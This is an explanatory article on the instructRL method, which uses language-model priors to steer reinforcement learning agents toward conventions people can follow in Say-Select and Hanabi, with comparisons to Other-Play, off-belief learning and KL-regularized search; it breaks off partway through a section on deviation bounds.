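# Language-model priors in reinforcement learning for coordination with people

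## Why self-play produces conventions that people cannot follow

Language-model priors steer reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, toward habits a human partner can follow. A person writes an instruction in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a preference over the agent's possible actions, and training pulls the agent toward that preference. Hu and Sadigh (2023) introduced one such method, instructRL, in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* and tested it in a small invented game and in the card game Hanabi. The method addresses a weakness of agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves. These agents often reach excellent scores together through private conventions and then fail with a human partner. A convention here is a shared and partly arbitrary rule for what an action means or how to respond to it.

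### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in light of what the agent has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole game, often with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones. Many methods work by estimating a Q-value for each action: the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and plays by its policy from then on. For a history τ and an action a,

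Q(τ, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one and so on, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and E stands for the average over everything the agent cannot foresee. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one.

In self-play, the learning agent controls every player, and this has produced superhuman play in chess and Go. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* why the choice of partner matters so little in such games. These games can have several equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one per player, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. When two players compete and one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can take a strategy from any of them without doing worse.

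Cooperative games, in which all players receive the same reward, offer no such guarantee. The value of a policy depends on the partner's policy, and two policies from different equilibria may be useless together even if each does very well with its own partner. The problem is worse when each player sees only part of the game's state, because actions then also convey information, and the players need a shared understanding of what each action means.

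### Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh designed a simple game called Say-Select to show the problem. Five balls lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. A random number are worth +1 point and the rest −1. Alice can see the values, but Bob is blindfolded. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits. If he picks one up, the team scores its value and the ball goes back on the table with a value of −1. Play continues until Bob quits.

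Most people would find the same solution, in which Bob picks the ball Alice names and quits when she says the same number twice in a row. The repetition works as a stop signal because the ball Bob has just taken is now worth −1, so Alice has no reason to ask for it again. If balls 2 and 5 are the good ones, she says "two, five, five" and the team earns 2 points.

Now suppose that both players shift every number up by one, with 5 wrapping round to 1. Alice says "three, one, one", Bob takes balls 2 and 5 and quits, and the team again earns 2 points. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair the five spoken numbers one-to-one with the five balls. All of them earn the same reward when both players share the pairing, so an agent that learns from reward alone has no reason to prefer the obvious one. But if Alice uses the plain code and Bob has learned the shifted one, her "two" sends him to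 ball 1 and her "five" to ball 4, and each wrong ball loses the team a point. Two agents that settle on codes at random have one chance in 120 of matching completely. On average, only one of the five numbers will mean the same ball to both.

The true number of solutions is larger, because Bob can also base his choice on the combination of Alice's last two numbers. Chance decides which code emerges. Hu and Sadigh show two policies that ordinary Q-learning reached from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events of a training run. Both policies are optimal in self-play, but neither is the one a person would expect. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe self-play conventions as the result of each agent adapting to its partner's random biases. If Bob happens to pick ball 4 a few times after hearing "two", Alice does best by saying "two" when she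 wants ball 4, and the accidental pairing becomes a convention.

### Hanabi and its two hinting styles

Hanabi is a far larger game with the same difficulty. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5.

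On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it, as in "your first and third cards are red". The team starts with eight hint tokens and uses one for each hint. It regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25, but it drops to zero if the team loses all three lives. Some studies let the team keep its points in that case, as Bard and colleagues note, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

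Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to identify fully all 25 cards that the team wants to play. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. Convention determines what they read into it, because a hint can tell the partner either to play a card now or to keep a card for later.

Hu and Sadigh describe a common way for experienced players to distinguish hints to play a card from hints to save one. Under a colour-based policy, a colour hint marks a card to play and a rank hint marks a card to save. A rank-based policy reverses these meanings. The two policies are equally sensible, but mixing them is dangerous. For example, a colour-based player might hold the last red 3 in the game before the red stack is ready for it. If a rank-based partner hints "red" to warn the player to save the card, the player will play it instead, and the team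 will lose a life and any chance of playing the red 3, 4 and 5.

### What each kind of score measures

The self-play score is the average reward of a team made up of copies of one agent. Cross-play pairs the agent with a partner it did not train with, and inter-seed cross-play uses separate runs of the same algorithm for this. For two runs A and B it averages the two possible seatings,

½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

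where J is the expected score and the subscript gives the seat. Then there is play with people. Because such tests are slow and costly, researchers often substitute a human proxy, an agent trained on records of human games.

A high self-play score is weak evidence of a high cross-play score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong self-play method, varying the seed and network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatch, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, cite a similar gap in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, where self-play agents in one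 kitchen scored 145 with themselves and −81 with agents trained from other seeds.

Good cross-play does not ensure good play with people. Every run of an algorithm may share a bias that leads to the same convention, and that convention may still be unfamiliar to people. In the Other-Play study, one self-play bot scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but 9.15 with members of a board game club, even though the teams kept their points after losing all their lives. Chirra and colleagues call high inter-seed cross-play a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for coordination with strangers. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with various agents and found that self-play and cross-play scores were also only weak-to-moderate predictors of which agents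 people preferred as partners.

### Remedies without language or human data

Other-Play, the method of the 2020 study, trains an agent to do well with partners who break ties differently. It uses a game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. During training, each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, so a code that depends on particular labels doesn't help. In a simpler game, two strangers must choose the same lever out of ten, where nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and two agents trained separately this way average about 0.11 points together. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, so two agents trained with it score 0.9. In Hanabi, the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points with the club members, while the self-play bot averaged 9.15. However, the method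 needs a list of the symmetries, and it leaves open any choice that is not a symmetry, including whether to hint by colour or by rank.

Off-belief learning (OBL) changes how agents interpret hints. The agent learns to act as if all past moves had come from a player who moves at random, while expecting sensible moves from now on. A random player's hint that a card is green still proves that the card is green, but the agent can infer nothing from the choice to give it, so no private code can form. Hu and colleagues tested this in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, scoring +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points or give up 5 points to let Bob look. Self-play agents used the light as a code, and when paired across runs they scored +10 or −10 depending on whether their codes agreed. OBL agents gave up the 5 points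 and scored +5 every time. This literal policy is level 1. Level 2 assumes that past moves came from level 1, which brings back some inference in a controlled way, and further levels repeat the step.

Population training exposes the agent to many conventions instead of suppressing them. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play partners for a version of Overcooked and saved each at three stages of skill. They then trained a new agent to play as well as possible with the whole pool. When paired with 114 human participants, the new agent delivered more dishes than a self-play agent did, and the participants preferred it. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game may need an unrealistically large pool.

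The OBL study compared several methods in two-player Hanabi, using a human proxy trained on games from an online board game site. The SAD agents came from the earlier study and had varied network designs, so their results are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
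| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play scores low with the proxy because its runs consistently adopted rank hints as the signal to play. They averaged 22.81 with a rank-hinting partner but 4.05 with a colour-hinting one. OBL does much better, though even level 4 scores about seven points less with the proxy than with itself. The proxy's own mistakes may explain some of that gap, since it scored only 17.46 in three-player games with copies of itself.

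*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that does not require listing symmetries. The researchers strongly rewarded randomness in the agents' choices during training, then had each agent take its most probable action. With an otherwise standard algorithm, agents from different training runs played Hanabi together nearly perfectly. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents trained with enough randomness to make separate runs agree played extremely poorly.

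These remedies give agents no basis for choosing a code in Say-Select. The game's rules attach no meaning to the spoken numbers, so reshuffling them is a symmetry, and Other-Play gives no reason to adopt any of the 120 codes, including the obvious one. An OBL agent at level 1 treats Alice's words as noise. An agent trained against all the codes needs many games to find out which one its partner uses, and Hu and Sadigh point out that a human partner may be changing their own play at the same time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the general point that removing arbitrary conventions does not by itself determine what the agents should coordinate around.

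### Agreeing in words

People often agree on conventions before the game begins. Hanabi players study written guides to conventions, and Chirra and colleagues give the example of casual soccer players agreeing on who will be in goal. In Say-Select, saying "pick the ball whose number I say" takes a few seconds and rules out 119 of the 120 codes.

A prior policy brings such an agreement into training. It is a fixed distribution over actions that gives more weight to those that fit the agreement. The learning rule pulls the agent toward this distribution while the agent continues to learn from reward. The distribution can come from records of human play where enough exist. Hu and Sadigh obtain it from a language model and a written instruction. In Say-Select the pull can be weak, because the 120 codes earn the same reward and a small preference is enough to decide between them.

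## Turning an instruction into a preference over actions

A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text, while a game-playing agent needs probabilities for its next move. Hu and Sadigh connect the two by describing the game in words. Their prior policy starts from an instruction that a person writes once and that stays the same throughout training. For each action the agent could take, a simple program adds a description of what the agent has just observed and a description of the action. The language model then scores the action.

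The scores s then become probabilities through a function called the softmax,

p(a) = exp(β s(a)) / Σ exp(β s(b)),

where the sum runs over all legal actions b. The scale β sets how sharply the prior separates good scores from bad ones. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the actions with the highest score. Dividing one probability by another gives

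p(a) / p(b) = exp(β [s(a) − s(b)]),

so the preference between two actions depends only on β and the difference in their scores. Hu and Sadigh obtain the scores in one way for Say-Select and in another for Hanabi.

### Completing a sentence in Say-Select

In Say-Select, only Bob has a prior, and Alice learns from reward alone. Bob's instruction is "I should select the same number as my partner". If Alice has just said 2, the program adds "My partner selected 2" and then the unfinished sentence "So I should select". The possible endings are the digits 1 to 5 for the five balls and 0 for quitting. The language model is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

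Hu and Sadigh describe the scores as the model's prediction losses for these endings. More likely text has a lower loss, so the softmax has to use the negative loss, which is the logarithm of the ending's probability. They set β to 1, so the formula rescales the six probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if GPT-J gave "2" a probability of 0.6 and each of the other five digits 0.02, the prior would give ball 2 a probability of about 86% and each other ball about 3%.

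This method suits Say-Select because every action is a single digit. It would work less well with longer descriptions, because a model's probability for a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long phrases therefore tend to score lower than short ones, even when they describe better moves.

The prompt contains only Alice's latest number, although the learning agent sees her last two. The prior is therefore the same for a first "five" and a repeated one, and in both cases it favours picking up ball 5. A model of any size would lack the information to determine from this prompt when to quit, although Hu and Sadigh describe this as a limitation of a model of this size. Bob has to learn the stop signal from reward, even though his prior favours picking up the ball.

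### Asking yes-or-no questions in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each hinting style. The colour instruction tells the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner names. If the partner does something else, such as discarding a card or naming a rank, the agent may hint a colour. The rank instruction is the same text with "color" and "rank" swapped.

The prompt starts with the instruction, followed by the word "Previously" and the partner's last move, then a question that starts with "Should I" and names one action. It ends with "Answer:", and the language model, a version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003, predicts the next word. The action scores 1 if "yes" is more likely than "no", and 0 otherwise. Because every question has the same two possible answers, the length of an action's description no longer matters much.

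Suppose the agent follows the colour instruction and its partner has just said that the cards at positions A and C are red. The program prompts GPT-3.5 with a yes-or-no question about each play and discard, such as whether to play the card at position A. It adds two questions about hints, one on whether to hint a colour and one on whether to hint a rank. GPT-3.5 outputs yes for playing A and C and no for everything else.

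Suppose also that the team has a hint token left and the partner's hand contains three colours and three ranks, so the agent has 16 legal moves. Two of them score 1 and fourteen score 0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and at β = 1 its denominator is 2e + 14, or about 19.4.

| Legal moves | Score | Probability of each at β = 1 | Probability of each at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A, play C | 1 | 14.0% | 25.7% |
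| Play B, D or E | 0 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Five discards | 0 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Three colour hints | 0 | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Three rank hints | 0 | 5.1% | 3.5% |

Hu and Sadigh use β = 1 for instructQ, the version of their method based on Q-learning, and β = 2 for instructPPO, which adjusts the policy directly. At β = 1, an approved move is only about 2.7 times as likely as a rejected one, and the two approved moves together get 28% of the probability. At β = 2, the ratio is about 7.4 and their share is 51%. No legal move gets a probability of zero, so a large enough difference in reward can always outweigh the prior.

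The prior in this example still leaves the agent much to learn. If the red stack needs a 2 and the agent holds the red 2 at A and the red 4 at C, playing C loses a life, but the prior rates the two plays equally. It also doesn't distinguish between hints of the same type, because the descriptions reduce all five colour hints to "hint color to my partner" and all five rank hints to another single phrase. After the partner discards, the prior therefore favours every legal colour hint equally, and the agent must learn from reward which colour to hint.

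### What the language model does not see

The prompt to GPT-3.5 omits the rules of Hanabi, the partner's hand, the stacks, the discard pile, the remaining tokens and lives, and every move before the partner's latest one. Hu and Sadigh kept the prompt this sparse because they expected a language model to struggle with a full description of the game, and because their instructions concern only how to respond to the partner's latest move.

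Hu and Sadigh give two reasons for reducing the model's answers to 0 or 1. First, the model has so little information about the position that it can offer only coarse guidance, which is enough to tip training toward one convention. Second, its exact probabilities include irrelevant preferences. In one case, the agent followed the rank instruction and the partner had identified the cards at A and C as 1s. The model gave a 4% probability of "yes" to playing the card at B and less than 0.01% to playing some of the other cards that the hint had not touched, though the answer for all of them should be a firm no. If the prior used these probabilities as weights, it would favour card B over those others by a factor of more than 400, whereas a yes in the actual prior raises a card's weight by a factor of 2.7 or 7.4. Reducing the answers to 0 or 1 gives all these cards a 0. Hu and Sadigh label hand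 positions with letters for a similar reason, since the model might confuse a "2nd" card with a card of rank 2.

Later models can make more use of a full description. In 2023 Hu and Sadigh wrote that even the largest language model did not play Hanabi at a human level. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models a text version of the game state and let them choose the moves themselves. The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The researchers also tried a richer prompt that added deductions about each card, general strategy advice and a request to reason through the probabilities. This prompt generally helped models that reason at length before answering, but it lowered the scores of all but one of the others. GPT-3.5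 is an older model that answers without such reasoning, so the sparse prompt was probably a sensible choice for it.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a benchmark for Hanabi agents, prompts a language model with the complete rules, the current observation and the H-group conventions, a written set used by an online community of players. The model then picks the move itself, so it has to handle the whole game, whereas instructRL uses the model only to link a hint to a response.

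### Why the answers fit in a table

The sparse prompt keeps the number of questions small. A partner's last move is a discard, a play or a hint. A hint names one of five colours or five ranks and points to one of the 31 non-empty sets of the five cards, so there are 310 possible hints. Adding the five discards, the five plays and the start of the game, when the partner has not yet moved, gives 321 descriptions. The agent's own actions reduce to 12 phrases: five plays, five discards and two kinds of hint. Each instruction therefore leads to 321 × 12 = 3,852 questions.

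Hu and Sadigh put these questions to GPT-3.5 before training and stored the answers. During training, the program looks up the scores and applies the softmax to the legal moves. The whole project cost roughly US$200 in fees, including tuning the instructions and running additional tests. The instructQ agents trained on 250,000 batches of 128 games each, so calling the model for every move would have cost far more.

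The table stays small only because the descriptions omit so much. If they included the partner's hand, each of the 321 descriptions would split into millions. Chirra and colleagues see the need to query a language model about individual actions as a drawback of instructRL, and they avoid it by having the model write a program instead. Another way to reduce the number of queries is to reuse answers in similar situations. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a method that learns when two states are similar enough to share an answer. It cut the number of queries by a factor of 3.8 to 4.7 and kept 96 to 98% of the performance.

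### How much error the prior can contain

The Hanabi instructions are so simple that Hu and Sadigh could write the correct answers as a short program and compare GPT-3.5's answers with it. For the colour instruction, the program accepts only playing the hinted cards after a colour hint and hinting a colour after anything else. With the final wording of the instructions, GPT-3.5's answers matched the program's on every question.

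That wording puts quotation marks around keywords such as "color" and "play". Without the quotation marks, the model made one mistake in 3,852 questions for each instruction. Under the colour instruction it approved playing the card at D after a hint about the card at E. Under the rank instruction it approved a colour hint after the partner had discarded.

A simpler instruction caused more errors. It told the agent to play cards whose colour the partner had named and "otherwise" to hint a colour, without listing the other cases. GPT-3.5 then gave 113 wrong answers for colour and 110 for rank, about 3% of the total. Of the 113 colour errors, 109 came after a rank hint. In two of the three examples that Hu and Sadigh print, the model wrongly approved playing a card whose rank the partner had just named, as an agent following the rival convention would.

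Hu and Sadigh trained new instructQ agents with these faulty priors and paired them with agents trained with the tuned instructions. An ordinary Q-learning agent with no prior is a useful comparison.

| Agent under test | Wrong answers in its prior | Score with tuned colour agents | Score with tuned rank agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned instruction, separate run | 0 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| Simpler instruction | 113 (colour), 110 (rank) | 23.75 | 23.71 |
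| No prior | none | 21.86 | 21.13 |

The errors lowered the score by 0.05 points for colour and 0.06 for rank. Leaving out the prior lowered it by about 1.9 and 2.6 points, so the faulty priors still provided nearly all of the benefit.

In a further test, Hu and Sadigh took the correct table and flipped randomly chosen entries from yes to no or from no to yes. Flipping 10 to 15% of the entries caused no noticeable loss in cross-play scores. Beyond that, the rank agents' scores fell faster at first than the colour agents' scores, but eventually levelled off higher.

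Arithmetic helps explain the tolerance for wrong entries. If a share x of the entries is wrong, an action that should be approved scores 1 − x on average and an action that should be rejected scores x. The average gap between them is 1 − 2x, which is still 0.7 when 15% of the entries are wrong. When 50% are wrong, the gap is zero and the prior contains no information about the convention.

However, random flips are a mild kind of error because they don't bias the prior in a consistent direction. The model's real mistakes clustered after one type of hint, and a prior with 15% of its entries wrong in that way could do more damage than the random test suggests. The starting point of training may also have helped, since all the Hanabi agents began from the same kind of off-belief learning policy. Hu and Sadigh found that this alone leads separate runs to the same solution.

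### Reading a rule and knowing people

A short program produces exactly the same table of scores, which also limits what the Hanabi experiment can show about language models. Hu and Sadigh's instruction supplied the knowledge that experienced players separate colour hints from rank hints, so GPT-3.5 only had to understand an "if" and an "otherwise" and apply them to a described move. Hu and Sadigh write that the prior "effectively captures the human preferences", but the tests support only the narrower claim that it captures the content of the instruction. Such a prior is still useful to someone who can describe a convention but cannot program.

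Supplying the convention itself would be a harder task for the model. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models without any agreed convention. One of their nine small games was a version of the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can signal with a light without losing points or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. The researchers told each model in the prompt that its partner would be an independent agent and asked it to play in a way that would score well with such partners.

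In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and acknowledged that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It still chose "light on" for the cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed dog. A prior taken from either model would have treated an arbitrary choice as common sense.

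The models were also inconsistent about which code was natural. Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, which should have helped any model with a consistent idea of the natural code. But GPT-5.2 went from paying to reveal the animal in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, also changed how several models played, although the rewards stayed the same. Newer models showed no steady improvement. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

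The cat-and-dog results support stating the convention explicitly when a game has several equally good ones, as instructRL does. They do not show that language models are ignorant of human conventions, because people have no settled convention for cats and lamps. Neither study directly tests whether models know such conventions. A direct test would leave out the instruction, ask a model how experienced Hanabi players read a colour hint, and compare its answer with records of their games.

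### Other ways to obtain a prior

Some later methods let the model write freely instead of scoring a fixed list of actions. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) describe the situation to a model, collect its replies and use simple rules to match each reply to a legal action. An action's prior probability is the chance that a reply is matched to it. They compared this method with scoring each action's text by its likelihood, using the same 7-billion-parameter model in a text game about household tasks. On its own, the model won 19% of games with free replies and none with likelihood scores.

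The gap may be due more to the scoring formula than to likelihoods in general. The formula Yan and colleagues print applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves rather than to their logarithms. Two actions with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 then receive almost the same weight, although the first is a hundred times likelier under the model. Since the probability of a whole phrase is usually tiny, the resulting prior is close to uniform. GPT-J's scores in Say-Select do not have this problem if they are logarithms, as the word "loss" implies.

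Free replies work well as a shortlist. When a learned value function chose among five replies, the success rate on the training tasks rose from 19% to 62%. But the agent cannot choose an action that appears in none of the current replies, however valuable it might be. This matters more in a game like Say-Select, where the agent must sometimes quit even though its prior ranks another action higher, than in a single-player task, where the aim is to learn faster.

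InstructRL also relies on one short instruction that applies to every turn, while a written guide to Hanabi conventions contains many rules for different situations. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) trained an agent to choose the relevant sentence from up to 64. One part of the agent compares the current state with every sentence and selects one, and another part follows it for the next ten moves. The agent was tested on a game about fighting monsters with the help of a manual. With one monster and shuffled, naturally worded text, it won 79% of games, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. With two monsters, it won 29%, compared with 24%.

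The agent's network takes the selected sentence as an additional input, so the method does not produce a prior over actions, and the game involves no partner. The agent also learns which sentences to select largely from reward. Reward would give it little help in choosing among conventions that all earn the same reward, because an agent in self-play would lose no reward by ignoring the sentence about colour hints. A combined method could use the selector to find the right rule and instructRL's questions to turn that rule into a prior over actions.

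A language model can also help agents choose whom to coordinate with. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026), Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna describe each agent's observation in words and prompt a small language model for a table of numbers between 0 and 1 for how closely each pair of agents should attend to each other. A neural network then uses the table to combine the agents' observations. The method scored best in three of four simulated tasks. In one of these, which included an opponent, it scored 62.9, compared with 38.8 for the best method without a language model. In the fourth, where each of two agents was given only the other's destination, it scored −34.4, behind a method with a fixed table, which scored −28.2.

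Larger models did not always produce better tables. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion from the same family, but one with 0.5 billion scored worse than every baseline in a task that involved jointly pushing an object. Such a table does not settle what signals mean. In Say-Select, it could lead Bob to listen to Alice, but he must do that under all 120 codes.

### Actions that words describe badly

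All these priors over actions require the actions to have names. Hu and Sadigh point out that many don't, such as the continuous joint angles of a robot arm. An instruction like "hand me the cup from the left" gives a language model little basis for deciding whether an elbow should bend by 40 degrees or 43, and there are infinitely many angles to ask about. Observations must also be put into words, and Hu and Sadigh suggest that image-captioning models could describe physical scenes, or that people could give instructions as video, but they tested neither idea.

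Shihab and colleagues use a language model to help choose a named action and a learned controller to convert that action into continuous movement. To describe the robot's numerical states in words, they first had people annotate 200 to 300 examples. In four simulated control tasks, the combined system earned slightly less reward than a standard learning method without a language model, for example 684 against 692 for a running robot. However, these tasks had no partner and so no convention to choose. In a shared task, a prior of this kind could influence which named action the robot selects, but it would not cover conventions in the movement itself, such as how quickly an arm should approach a person's hand.

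## Adding the preference to the learning rule

Once every legal action has a prior probability, the learning rule has to weigh that probability against reward. Hu and Sadigh use a regularization weight, λ, to set how much reward the agent will give up to follow the prior. They add the prior to two standard algorithms. InstructQ changes how Q-learning picks actions, and instructPPO adds a penalty to PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

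### InstructQ

Ordinary Q-learning improves its estimates one move at a time. After the agent takes action aₜ at history τₜ and receives the reward rₜ, the algorithm moves Q(τₜ, aₜ) toward the target

rₜ + γ Q(τₜ₊₁, a′),

where a′ is the action with the highest Q-value at the agent's next turn. InstructQ keeps this target but picks a′ differently:

a′ = argmax [Q(τₜ₊₁, a) + λ log p(a)].

Here p is the prior at the new history, and argmax means the action a that maximizes the sum in brackets. The agent chooses its moves by maximizing the same sum, except for occasional random moves to explore. With λ = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning.

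The prior influences which action the agent picks but does not change the game's reward. Suppose playing a card follows the instruction and would bring an expected 18.0 further points, while a discard would bring 18.1. If λ is large enough, the agent plays the card, and the target uses 18.0 with no bonus for following the instruction. Q therefore still estimates the points that the agent will score with the policy that the prior has slightly changed.

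As a result, the agent doesn't steer the game toward positions where the instruction is easy to follow. Hu and Sadigh mention an alternative that would make it do so, which is to subtract λ log(π(a)/p(a)) from the reward at every move, where π is the agent's policy. The agent would then consider the penalty for future departures from the prior when it chooses its current move.

The update in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is a direct predecessor of instructQ's. It uses the same target and exploration rule, and differs only in its prior, which comes from behavioral cloning instead of a language model. Behavioral cloning trains a model to predict the actions people took in recorded games, in this case about 235,000 games of Hanabi.

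The two methods use the update for different purposes. In the 2022 study, the learning agent's partner was a fixed model of human play, so its conventions were set before training. The prior, with λ = 0.1, kept the agent's play close to human habits and broke near-ties between actions. In instructQ, the partner learns too, and the prior has to help determine which convention the pair adopts.

### InstructPPO and a misprinted sign

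PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, trains a network that outputs action probabilities. It raises the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average at that history and lowers the probability of the rest. The advantage, A = Q − V, measures the difference, where V is the average. InstructPPO should maximize

J = E[R] − λ KL(π‖p),

where R is the total reward and the KL divergence is

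KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Hu and Sadigh print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for moving away from the prior. The rest of their paper shows that they mean a penalty. For each move, the loss that training minimizes is

−log π(aₜ) Aₜ + λ KL(π‖p),

and a plus sign in a loss discourages distance. The alternative reward above also has the minus sign in the right place, because log(π(a)/p(a)) averaged over the agent's own actions is exactly KL(π‖p).

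Hu and Sadigh do not change how V is trained, so the advantage in this loss includes only the game's reward. InstructPPO, like instructQ, therefore accounts for the prior at the current move but not for penalties later in the game.

### The policy behind both versions

For a single decision with fixed Q-values, the best trade-off between reward and prior has a simple formula. The task is to find the probabilities π(a) that maximize

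Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖p).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/p(a)) to have the same value for every action, which gives

π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all actions gives the probabilities. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula in the Hanabi version of piKL, a method that searches for good moves while staying close to a policy cloned from human play.

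Taking logarithms of piKL's formula and multiplying by λ gives λ log π(a) = Q(a) + λ log p(a) − c, where c is the same for all actions. InstructQ therefore always picks the most probable action under piKL's policy, while instructPPO's penalty favours that policy's whole distribution.

When λ is very large, exp(Q/λ) is close to 1 for every action and the policy nearly matches the prior. When λ is very small, nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest Q-value, and the prior matters only for ties. The table shows how the policy changes with λ when the prior approves one of two actions and rejects the other. It uses instructPPO's prior scale, β = 2, and assumes that the approved action is worth 0.1 points less than the rejected one.

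| λ | Probability of the approved action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 1 | 87.0% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% |
| 0.05 | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% |

If the two actions had equal value, the approved one would have a probability of 88.1% at every λ, the same as under the prior alone.

Jacob and colleagues observed both extremes in Hanabi. Their cloned policy scored 8.81 points in self-play when it sampled its moves, and its top choice matched 63.6% of human moves. Search with no pull toward this policy scored 20.23 but matched only 25.3% of human moves. At large λ, the score fell back toward the cloned policy's, reaching 15.23 at λ = 10.

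Intermediate weights did better than either extreme. At λ = 2 the search scored 21.63 and matched 62.4% of human moves, and at λ = 0.5 it scored 23.11 and matched 56.0%. Regularizing toward the cloned policy probably raised the score because each player's search assumed that the partner would follow that policy. Regularization kept both players close enough to it for the assumption to be roughly right.

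### What the prior is worth in points

The prior's softmax makes the effect of λ easy to calculate. For any two actions,

λ log p(a) − λ log p(b) = λβ [s(a) − s(b)],

where s is the language model's score. In Hanabi the scores are 0 or 1, so each approved action gets a bonus of λβ over each rejected one. InstructQ uses β = 1 and starts with λ = 0.15. At that stage an approved action wins unless some rejected action has a Q-value more than 0.15 points higher. In the last stage of training λ is about 0.009, and so is the margin.

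The bonus doesn't help the agent choose among approved actions, because all of them receive it. It also has no effect when no approved action is legal. Suppose an agent follows the colour instruction and its partner spends the team's last token on a rank hint. The only approved actions are then colour hints, which the agent cannot give without a token, so it chooses by Q-values alone.

In Say-Select the scores are graded, and λ is 0.25. When Alice repeats a number, picking up that ball scores one point less than quitting, but the prior still favours the ball. The bonus outweighs this difference only if the prior makes the ball more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as quitting. If GPT-J gave the ball a probability of 0.6 and quitting 0.02, the ratio would be 30 and the bonus 0.25 × log 30, or about 0.85 points, so Bob would learn to quit.

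The 0-or-1 scores in Hanabi limit how strongly the prior can favor one action over another, but a cloned model has no such limit. If it gives one action a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0001, λ = 0.1 already gives the first a bonus of about 0.85 points over the second. The same λ can therefore have a weak effect with one prior and a strong effect with another. The scale of the rewards also matters. Jacob and colleagues needed much larger weights in Hanabi than in games where the outcome is a number between 0 and 1.

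### How much a player could gain by deviating

Small bonuses could still add up over a game. The total has an upper limit if the Q-values are exact at every history, training has converged and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

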